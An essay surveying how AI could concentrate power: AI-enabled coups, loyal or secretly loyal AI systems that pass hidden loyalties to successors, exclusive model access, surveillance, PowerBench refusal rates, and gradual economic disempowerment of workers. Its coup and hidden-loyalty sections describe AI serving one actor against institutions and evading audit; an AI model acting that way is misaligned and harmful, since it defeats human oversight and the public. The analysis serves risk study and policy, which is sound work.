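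The controller's power likewise depends on many people, such as the technicians who maintain it, the company that supplies its electricity and the neighbours who accept its schedule. As long as some of these people can refuse to cooperate and are willing to listen to the households, the households have a way to regain some influence. The households would lose that option if machines took over these roles too.

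## Could AI let a few people rule without the support of the many?

Political writers have long argued that every ruler depends on people who could refuse to cooperate. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and that the people he oppresses supply the rest. If they stopped serving him, he would fall without anyone fighting him.

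La Boétie thought that people keep serving partly because so many of them profit from it. Five or six people close to the tyrant share in his plunder, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1741 that because the governed always have more force than their governors, "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". But some people's opinions matter more than others'. Hume added that a Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, as long as he persuaded his guards to follow him.

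### Whose support does a ruler need?

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues turned this idea into a model called selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Leaders in the model want to stay in office, so they must keep a "winning coalition" of essential supporters happier than a rival would.

Suppose the valley's warden collects 600 sacks of grain a year in water fees and spends it all on keeping his job. If he needs the support of only ten armed guards, he can pay each of them 60 sacks. If he needs the votes of 51 households, he can pay each fewer than 12. He would do better to use the grain to mend the canal, if that added 20 sacks to every household's harvest. So leaders who need many supporters tend to provide things that benefit everyone, while leaders who need only a few tend to pay them off. A warden whose gates guarded themselves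 would need neither guards nor voters, so nothing would force him to mend the canal, though he might still do it out of kindness.

Dictators have had more to fear from insiders, such as soldiers and officials, than from the public. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. Dictators have therefore long been able to rule without the support of most people, and AI might let them rule without the support of insiders too.

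### Arendt's exception

In her 1969 essay, Arendt argued that rulers need some people's support unless they have robot soldiers, which might let "one man with a pushbutton" destroy anyone he pleased. She mentioned a forecast that such robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still consist mostly of people, which is a reason to be wary of confident predictions about when robots will replace them.

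The exception itself is sound, because a machine, unlike a soldier, has no relatives in the crowd and does not fear being held responsible for a massacre if the government falls.

However, human soldiers do not reliably protect people's freedom. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Most of the attempts needed soldiers willing to join in. An army of machines that obeyed only lawful orders could make it harder for a general to overthrow an elected government, whereas the danger Arendt described comes from machines that obey one person whatever the law says.

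### What counts as extreme concentration?

In their 2026 essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the term by three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched.

This definition excludes much that people might call concentration of power. A company does not meet it merely by earning a fortune from AI. A government that uses AI to spy on most of its citizens might meet the first two conditions, but would fail the third if voters could still remove it. Stead and Hobbs also seem to mean a majority of people worldwide, since they write of global disempowerment. The United States has only about 4% of the world's population, so even a permanent dictatorship there would meet the definition only if its power reached far beyond its borders.

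The second condition requires someone to actually use their power against people. On Philip Pettit's account, a ruler with an unstoppable robot army already dominates everyone, even if he leaves them alone. Pettit's view seems better for deciding when to worry, because by the time such a ruler turned on people it would be too late to stop him. The narrower definition, which includes the second condition, is more useful for identifying the worst outcomes.

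Stead and Hobbs list several ways power could become entrenched. AI could replace the ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who have historically been able to remove a leader. A country with a growing lead in AI could stop facing serious challenges from abroad. A ruler's values could also outlive him if AI systems kept enforcing them. Many dictatorships have softened or collapsed after the dictator died, so this would remove one of the few limits on tyranny that work without anyone having to resist.

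### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of how a small group might get this far. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and identify three risk factors.

The first is that AI systems in an army or government might be loyal to its leader alone. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a country is in a tense standoff with a rival and hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never specify which takes priority. Some of the robots would then obey an illegal order from the head of state. Writing better instructions is difficult because in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves may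 disagree about what is legal.

The second is that AI systems might have secret loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. If AI systems did most of the work of developing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and few people would be able to notice. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that this would have been very hard to do in secret in 2025, and that detection methods will improve too. But they worry that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its models.

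The third is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues start from a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies. Even 1 million would give whoever controlled the company a larger expert staff than most governments have.

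These risk factors can reinforce one another. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to excellent strategic advice could use it to work out how to bring loyal machines into the army. A plotter might not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

Davidson and colleagues cite an incident from 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered the Justice Department to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, and the third in line carried out the order. The prosecutor still lost his job, but the refusals made it clear to the public that something was badly wrong, and the outcry contributed to Nixon's fall. If an AI system had simply processed the dismissal, there would have been no resignations to alert the public.

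The argument is about what very capable AI would make possible. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup, and the first two risk factors also require institutions to put AI in positions of trust. So the argument is a good reason to take precautions, but we can't use it to judge how likely a coup is.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. The broader problem of power centralisation came fourth for severity over the next five years, with 3.47 out of 5, though the top three all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies made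 reasonable efforts to prevent it. It was among the top three concerns of 23.5% of them, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

The experts' 18% estimate covers more than the chance of an AI-backed dictatorship. The category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. An expert who expected a few companies to cause that much economic damage could have given a high figure without expecting a coup. The survey does show that concern about concentration of power extends well beyond the few researchers who study coups.

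### The Pentagon's new command

The United States military is already reorganising to make more use of autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start work in late 2027 and will develop robotic and autonomous capabilities across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Two months later, its planners issued a memo setting near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

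The plan shows that military leaders consider these systems important enough for a command of their own, but not that they intend to do without people who can refuse orders. Military drones still need people to plan and supervise missions and to repair the aircraft, and a new headquarters does not by itself remove that need.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The plan could make this harder to ensure by putting autonomous forces under one commander. But Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that the army, navy and other services will each have their own component command, which might keep control more dispersed. It would be more informative to know how many people must agree before the machines can use force, and what the machines do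 when given an unlawful order.

### Surveillance without informers

Rulers also need people to find out who opposes them. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. Software that recognises faces and reads messages could do much of their work.

The best evidence that AI surveillance helps rulers comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local government purchases with news reports of unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology worked, they looked at good weather, when people protest more. The increase in unrest was smaller where governments had bought more of the technology. Because officials can't control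 the weather, this is better evidence than a simple comparison of places with and without cameras. But news reports miss many protests, and governments that bought cameras may have become stricter in other ways.

The political scientist Xu Xu found in 2021 that as Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance, they spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly content when it does not know who its opponents are, but can arrest them once it does. In the valley, a warden who knew which three households were plotting against him could arrest them and put off mending the canal.

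In Mark Granovetter's example of the hundred people in a square, the police could prevent the whole riot by removing the one person who needs to see only a single rioter before joining. Surveillance that identifies such people early could therefore have a large effect with few arrests. But it did not stop people in several Chinese cities from protesting against the government's strict Covid rules in November 2022, and within weeks the government abandoned most of those rules. Police officers later traced some of the protesters through their phones, but those officers could have refused to make the arrests. Surveillance has so far reduced the number of people a ruler needs, but rulers still need some people to carry out their orders.

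### Who controls an AI company?

If exclusive access is a danger, it matters who can give orders at the leading AI companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one company's formal rules, as set out in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, so it could outvote someone who bought every ordinary share. The special share pays no profits, so the founders can give away nearly all their stock and keep control. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

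But a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects most of the board. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. According to KSL's Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone. Staggered terms make it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly.

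So the arrangement weakens investors' check on the founders and adds a check by the trustees. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the trustees act, and some investors might have pushed the company to take more risks. Shares with extra votes are fairly common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

Even with control of the votes, the founders still need employees, customers, computing suppliers and the government's tolerance, so they do not control society. Exclusive access depends most on who inside the company can run its most capable models, for what purposes, and who else would find out, none of which we can learn from the voting rules. Trustees who can replace the directors can only respond to misuse that someone tells them about.

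### Wouldn't everyone else have AI too?

One reply to these worries is that rivals and citizens will also have AI, so nobody will gain a decisive advantage. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse propose to ensure this by spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and by keeping the best AI available to many parties.

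Control of the hardware is currently concentrated in a few companies. According to figures that Stead and Hobbs cite, Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This does not make these companies rulers, since Nvidia does not control the chips it has sold and the three cloud companies compete with one another. But most citizens rent their AI from a handful of firms, and in a crisis a government could order those firms to cut off citizens' access.

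People can also run some models on their own machines, but equal access to a model does not bring equal power. If a government ran ten million copies and an opposition movement ran a thousand, the government would have 10,000 times as much AI labour, even though both used the same model. The movement could still use its copies to check official claims or trace stolen money, but good advice would not let it stop an armoured vehicle.

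The reply is therefore more convincing about a company or general who tries to seize power with no initial advantage, because other companies, courts and states would have AI to help them notice and resist. It is weaker for a head of state who already commands the army. And if five rival companies prevented one another from taking over, no single person would rule, but the public might have no more say than before.

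### Machines need builders and maintainers

Another reply is that no ruler can do without people entirely, because somebody has to build, program and repair the machines. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), the political theorist Roger Berkowitz finds this reply weak. He agrees that no tyrant is fully autonomous, but he thinks an electrician or programmer can justify doing their job for a violent state far more easily than a soldier can justify killing dissenters.

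This seems right about conscience, since a technician who replaces a battery may never learn what the drone did next. But it may underrate the technicians' leverage. Mancur Olson explained that small groups find it easier to act together, and two hundred irreplaceable specialists might be able to stop an army by refusing to work, so a ruler would have good reason to treat them well.

But that would do little for everyone else. In selectorate theory, a ruler who needs only two hundred people can keep them loyal with private rewards, as the warden does with his ten guards. The technicians could demand elections or public services, but they could settle for large salaries instead. Their leverage would shrink as AI and robots learned to do the repairs. The need for technicians may therefore delay rule without human supporters by years, and it gives a few people a chance to resist, but it does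 not preserve the influence of the many.

### Can laws and built-in rules prevent it?

The most hopeful reply is that governments and developers can forbid AI systems from helping anyone seize power illegitimately. If this worked, AI could be more dependable than human officials, because nobody could sway it with bribes or threats against family members.

There is some evidence on how current models behave. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, wrote 576 requests for help with changing who has power, and sent them to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They compared these with 192 requests that involved no change in power but that a cautious model might still refuse. The average refusal rates were:

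| What the user wanted | Refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something sensitive that shifts no power | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused most often when the user wanted to take power from someone else. The rate of 23.6% is 6 percentage points higher than the first two rates combined, so something about taking power besides one side's gain and the other's loss seems to make the models refuse more. The increase in refusals from individuals to societies did not appear in the comparison requests, so the models were not just more likely to refuse large-scale topics in general.

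But on average they helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Whether the user was a newcomer or already dominant made no detectable difference within any one type of request, and only a small difference when Martorell and colleagues pooled the three types. A rule against concentrating power would presumably be stricter for dominant users.

These results do not show that the models would assist a coup, because the requests mentioned no illegal or harmful methods, and there is often nothing wrong with taking power from someone, as when an employee competes for the boss's job. The test also covered only the first reply in each conversation, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, switching it on made refusals less common.

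Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% for the most compliant model to 35% for the strictest. If one model refuses, a user can ask another, but someone recruiting officers for a coup can't ask around as freely, because each officer he approaches might report him. For AI refusals to be as strong a check as human refusals, all the capable systems would have to refuse, or some would have to alert someone.

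Built-in rules also do little against people who can remove them. An executive with access to a version of the model without its usual restrictions would not encounter the refusals that *PowerBench* measured. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security measures that also bind senior executives, independent audits for secret loyalties, and government contracts that forbid partisan use. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised system would not control everything.

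Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, but they point out that some can't be removed without other people's agreement, and that leaders may never consider seizing power if no easy opportunity appears. They also think that even powerful people have reason to support such limits, since none of them can be sure who would end up in control. This is plausible while generals, judges and executives can still obstruct one another, but less so as AI systems take over their staff's work. The safeguards are therefore most likely to last if governments adopt them while human officials can still refuse to dismantle them.

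## What happens to people's influence when their work is no longer needed?

Employers and governments listen to people partly because they depend on their work, much as a ruler depends on soldiers and officials. If AI did most people's work, employers and governments would have less reason to listen, even if nobody was trying to gain power over others.

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, stated the general principle. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

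P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can give or withhold, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. An employee depends little on their employer if they could start a similar job across the street, and much more if the nearest such job is in another city.

The employer also depends on the employee, which gives the employee *leverage*, the influence people have when they can withhold cooperation that others need. People can use leverage to demand more than pay. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance someone could overcome, whatever the demand. Workers can demand a safer workshop from a firm that needs them, and citizens can demand a parliament from a king who needs their taxes.

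When two parties depend on each other equally, each still has power over the other, because each can get a lot from the other. If they stop depending on each other, both lose that power. Suppose a worker retires on a good pension and the firm replaces her with a machine. She no longer has to obey her boss, but she also loses her say in what the firm does.

### How a cheap machine removes leverage

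Suppose a worker's labour is worth 100 a day to an employer, and a machine could do the same job for 150. If the worker refuses to work, the employer will leave the job undone, because the machine would cost more than the job is worth. The worker can therefore demand up to 100 a day.

If the machine costs only 20, an employer whose worker refuses will buy the machine. The worker can then demand at most 20, even though the worker is as skilled as before and the work is still worth 100. In general, a worker can demand at most the value of the work or the cost of replacing the worker, whichever is lower.

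A fall in the machine's cost from 150 to 100 therefore does not change this maximum, but every further fall reduces it. Machines could improve for years without weakening workers' position and then weaken it quickly, so steady wages are poor evidence that such a decline is far away.

The least a worker will accept depends on what other work is available. If the worker could earn 40 elsewhere, the two sides will settle on a wage between 40 and 100 while the machine costs 150. Once the machine costs 20, the employer will pay no more than 20, so the worker leaves for the other job. Many people displaced by earlier machines found other work in this way, because a machine like the power loom could weave but could not do other jobs, such as keeping accounts. A machine that could do nearly every job would lower the most that employers would pay in all of them, and the job that paid 40 might soon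 pay 20 as well.

### What the weaker side can do

Emerson derived four ways to make an unequal relationship more equal. Applied to workers who depend on an employer, they are:

1. The workers come to want what the employer provides less, for example by living more cheaply.
2. They find another source of it, such as a different job, a public income or shares in a company.
3. The employer comes to want what the workers provide more, perhaps because customers insist on human nurses.
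4. The employer loses access to alternatives, for example because the workers form a union or a law restricts the machine.

He distinguished all of these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its values so that obeying hurts less. A worker who comes to see long hours as a virtue suffers less from them, but the employer has as much power as before.

The first two reduce the employer's power over the workers, while the last two increase the workers' power over the employer. This difference matters for proposals about AI because a public income could free people from having to please a boss, but it would not give anyone a reason to need them.

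### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why economies, states and cultures, despite many failures, give people roughly what they want. Partly, this is because people deliberately steer these systems, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But they think it may matter even more that none of these systems can run without human labour and thought. People easily overlook this because they have never seen a society where it wasn't true.

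People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and they have money to spend mainly because they do useful work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the United States economy, so what people want largely determines what firms produce. If AI did the work, people would no longer get most of their income from wages. Unless they got money another way, firms would have less reason to make things for them.

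States have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need helped make governments more responsive. A government has a reason to build schools if it wants skilled taxpayers, and to grant rights if it wants willing soldiers. If it could tax AI companies instead and automate its offices and police, it would lose much of its reason to do either. Citizens might still vote while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and even what existing laws meant.

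Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition among ideas and customs that survive by spreading from person to person. An ideology can spread even if it harms its followers, but one that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could remove this limit, since an ideology could then survive without human followers.

Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. What people wrote about Sydney became training data, and other companies' models will now imitate the personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that AI can help keep a cultural pattern going, but people did much of the spreading and the harm was small. The cultural part of the argument is more speculative than the other two.

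Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the three systems would correct one another, with the state, for instance, protecting people whom the economy no longer needed. One reason is that influence can do harm as well as good when it passes from one system to another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies that profited from replacing workers could likewise pay for campaigns against rules that would slow them down.

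A remedy in one system can also make people more dependent on another. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money again without depending on employers, but they would need the government far more than it needed them. In Emerson's terms, this dependence would increase the state's power over them.

This can happen without anyone seizing power. A firm that replaces its analysts with better and cheaper AI gains customers, so its rivals do the same. Firms can also copy AI systems instead of training new staff, and they don't owe payroll taxes or a minimum wage for AI. Automation may speed up simply because people expect it. If students avoid accounting because they expect AI to take it over, and firms stop training accountants for the same reason, good human accountants will become scarce and AI will look even better by comparison.

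By the time people want to reverse course, doing so could be expensive. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a company board that overrules its AI systems and sees the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. The AI is perfectly obedient and the directors are free to ignore it, but few of them would accept such a loss.

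Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost influence. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. This requires more assumptions, because governments would have to let people go without food and housing in a very rich economy.

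The argument depends on how much institutions serve people because they need them. If laws, habits and sympathy would mostly keep institutions serving people anyway, much less would change when that need ended. There has never been a society that did not need its people, so this cannot be tested directly. The closest evidence comes from governments that do not need their people's taxes.

### Are oil states a fair comparison?

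Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government lives largely on foreign income from something like oil, which few of its people help to produce. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could put every government in this position, which they call the "intelligence curse". They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because those people bring in money or could threaten the organisations' power. If AI brought in the money instead, the first reason would disappear, and better surveillance and weapons could remove the second.

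*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), the best-known study of the question, covers 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether countries that relied more on oil exports had lower scores five years later, after allowing for income, religion, earlier scores and other factors. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower because of it. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the idea that governments listen to people they need, because farming employs many more people than drilling and usually brings less money directly to the government.

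Ross considered several explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low, so fewer people demand a say in how officials spend them. These governments can also buy support or pay for more police and soldiers. Oil can also make a country rich without the changes in education and work that often accompany democracy.

The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross's model predicts that if a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 per person began to export $10 billion of oil a year, its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points. With an income of $8,000 per person, it would fall by only 0.16 points. Large oil discoveries had no discernible effect in countries like Norway and Britain.

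The results also depend on the method. Countries differ in ways that researchers cannot measure, so a stricter test compares each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant in such a test. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no evidence that resource wealth holds back democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

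Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the late 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They also object that Haber and Menaldo counted oil states that had become more democratic as evidence against a curse, without comparing them to countries with little oil, which had changed much more.

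Their explanation is that a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and began to collect the money themselves. If this is right, democracy weakens when a government controls income that does not come from its citizens, and oil has little effect until it provides such income. The effects of AI profits might therefore depend on whether they went to governments, private companies or a wide range of shareholders.

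Researchers still disagree about how oil affects democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, argues more narrowly that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer, which seems fairly well supported for recent decades. The evidence that oil money undermines established democracies is much weaker, and people in Europe or North America would most want to know whether AI could undermine theirs.

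A government that needs little tax revenue does not always neglect its people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share resource income when they fear a revolt. People in Oman may therefore have had leverage through the threat of revolt, and AI could weaken that leverage too.

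Norway is the most encouraging case, since it has put its oil income into a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and pay taxes. Norway is evidence that a democracy can survive a large income that does not depend on its citizens' work, but much weaker evidence that a democracy can survive when no one needs its citizens' work at all.

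### Have American workers already lost ground?

If AI were making workers less necessary, their share of what the economy produces might fall. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits were 52.7% of output in American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employees' compensation at 49.6% of all domestic income. The two measures cover different parts of the economy, but both are at or near record lows.

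Most of the decline in workers' share of business output came before today's AI. The share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It was still 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). So workers had already lost at least seven of the roughly eleven percentage points lost since 2000 when the first widely used chatbots appeared. Economists have blamed imports, weaker unions, the growth of a few very profitable companies and older kinds of automation.

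Labour's share also fell by a full point between the first and third quarters of 2026. AI may have contributed, but it could have done so without replacing anyone. Companies that sell chips make large profits with relatively few employees, so a boom in building data centres lowers labour's share even if offices keep all their staff.

Over the year to the third quarter, workers' average hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%. This gap resembles the early stages of relative disempowerment, but it also resembles many earlier periods when profits grew faster than wages. Crosby reports that unemployment was still relatively low, which suggests that employers still needed most people.

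The labour share is also an imperfect measure of leverage. In the example above, the machine's cost could fall from 150 to 101, weakening workers' leverage, without changing anyone's pay or the labour share. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise early in automation, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and then collapse before machines can do everything. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and ordinary capital, which might give earlier warning. They also say that labour's share of the American economy has stayed at around 60% for over a century, but that figure comes from a different dataset and fits poorly with the official business figures since 2000.

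### Would votes be enough?

One reply is that people in democracies would keep their votes. Politicians need votes to stay in office and cannot get them from machines, so voters would have leverage even if nobody needed their work. Democracies already spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working, and parties find pensioners hard to ignore when they vote in large numbers.

This is a strong reply where elections decide who governs. But pensions also have the support of many people with economic leverage, because pensioners have working children and today's taxpayers expect to grow old. We don't know how well a state would treat its people if hardly any of them worked. Votes also give people leverage only while a government that loses an election has to leave office. Officials and soldiers now help to make it leave by refusing to serve a defeated president, and AI might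 replace them.

Voters would also have to use their influence in time. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied how politicians talk about AI and work, using about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find and classify the relevant speeches and checked a sample against human judgements. Only 5,317 speeches, about one in 285, dealt with AI and work at all. The responses that politicians proposed fell into four groups:

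| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investing in AI and helping firms to adopt it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting its use | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating people for lost work or income | 2.3% |

About nine in ten relevant speeches by the radical left described AI as a threat to work. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly described it as an opportunity. The radical right did too, although earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but proposed investment more often than restriction.

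The study gives little evidence that parliaments are preparing for a time when people need an income without work. Training, the most widely shared proposal across parties, helps only while there are jobs that people do better or more cheaply than machines. But the low figure for compensation does not mean that politicians would abandon people who lost their jobs. Most of these countries already have unemployment benefits, and Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people have lost work to AI so far to form a political force. They also count robot taxes as regulation, which makes interest in redistribution look somewhat smaller than it is.

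### Would owning the machines be enough?

People could also live on profits instead of wages. If everyone owned shares in the companies that ran the AI, automation would make everyone richer, and as owners they could in principle decide what the companies did.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that ownership would not protect people's influence for long. Europe's landed aristocrats owned much of the wealth when industrialisation began, but they gradually lost their leading position to people who understood and ran the new industries. Human shareholders could end up in a similar position if AI systems made all the investments and managed all the firms. They would hold the legal title but rely on the AI to tell them what they owned and what to do with it.

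A recent legal proposal shows how far ownership and management could separate. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) recommends a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would have to own. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then sign contracts, spend money and delegate tasks to other AI systems. The main purpose is to ensure a court can find someone responsible when an AI causes harm. Humans would still own the company, but an owner who never learned what it was doing would have little influence over it.

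Millidge's comparison is more worrying for influence than for income. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations after they stopped leading the economy, and millions of people today receive dividends from companies whose work they could not explain. Courts have protected passive owners reasonably well in stable countries. The aristocrats lost out to people who wanted wealth and position for themselves, whereas AI managers might have no such aims. But if AI managers pursued their own aims, owners who could not check the managers' work would be slow to notice.

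Ownership would also have to be much more widespread. Someone who loses their job and has no savings cannot buy shares, so the transfer of ownership would have to happen before people lose their jobs, or the government would have to arrange it.

### Could slow adoption protect people?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to change its procedures, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes.

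In the example of the worker and the machine, such costs add to the machine's price. If the machine costs 20 a day to run but reorganising the business around it adds another 90, replacing the worker costs 110 and the worker can still demand up to 100. People could therefore keep their leverage for years after AI became able to do their jobs. That would give them time to secure an income or better laws while employers and governments still need them.

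But firms pay most of the cost of reorganising only once. New firms that start with AI avoid much of it, and established firms may reorganise when they begin to lose customers. Kapoor and colleagues are therefore more convincing about how fast the change will happen than about where it will end. They also address a somewhat different question, since Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe a slow process.

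### Taxing the machines

Governments could make AI more expensive, or at least collect some of the revenue from it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research on a *token tax*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a dollar for tokens would owe the government ten cents.

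Their main concern is that automation shrinks the tax base. They use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of the whole economy:

maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is labour's share. ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1 and labour receives 60% of income, the maximum is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5% of the economy. If labour's share fell to 20%, the maximum would be 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. A government that now relies on taxing wages would have to find money elsewhere at a time when more people needed its help.

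Governments could collect a token tax where people use AI, so countries without AI companies of their own would also benefit. Companies might under-report their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud providers that run the models to check the counts. If that failed, the tax would be based on typical usage, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system from inside. They acknowledge that enforcement is harder when a company runs a model on its own computers, and that countries with leading AI companies might block the tax.

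The tax would do little to restore workers' leverage. A 10% tax would raise the price of the machine in the example from 20 to 22, and restoring the worker's original maximum of 100 would take a tax of 400%. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI that businesses use to produce other goods and services, so an employer who replaced staff with such AI might pay no tax. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it fits poorly with a common reason for taxing robots, which is to stop the tax system from favouring machines over people.

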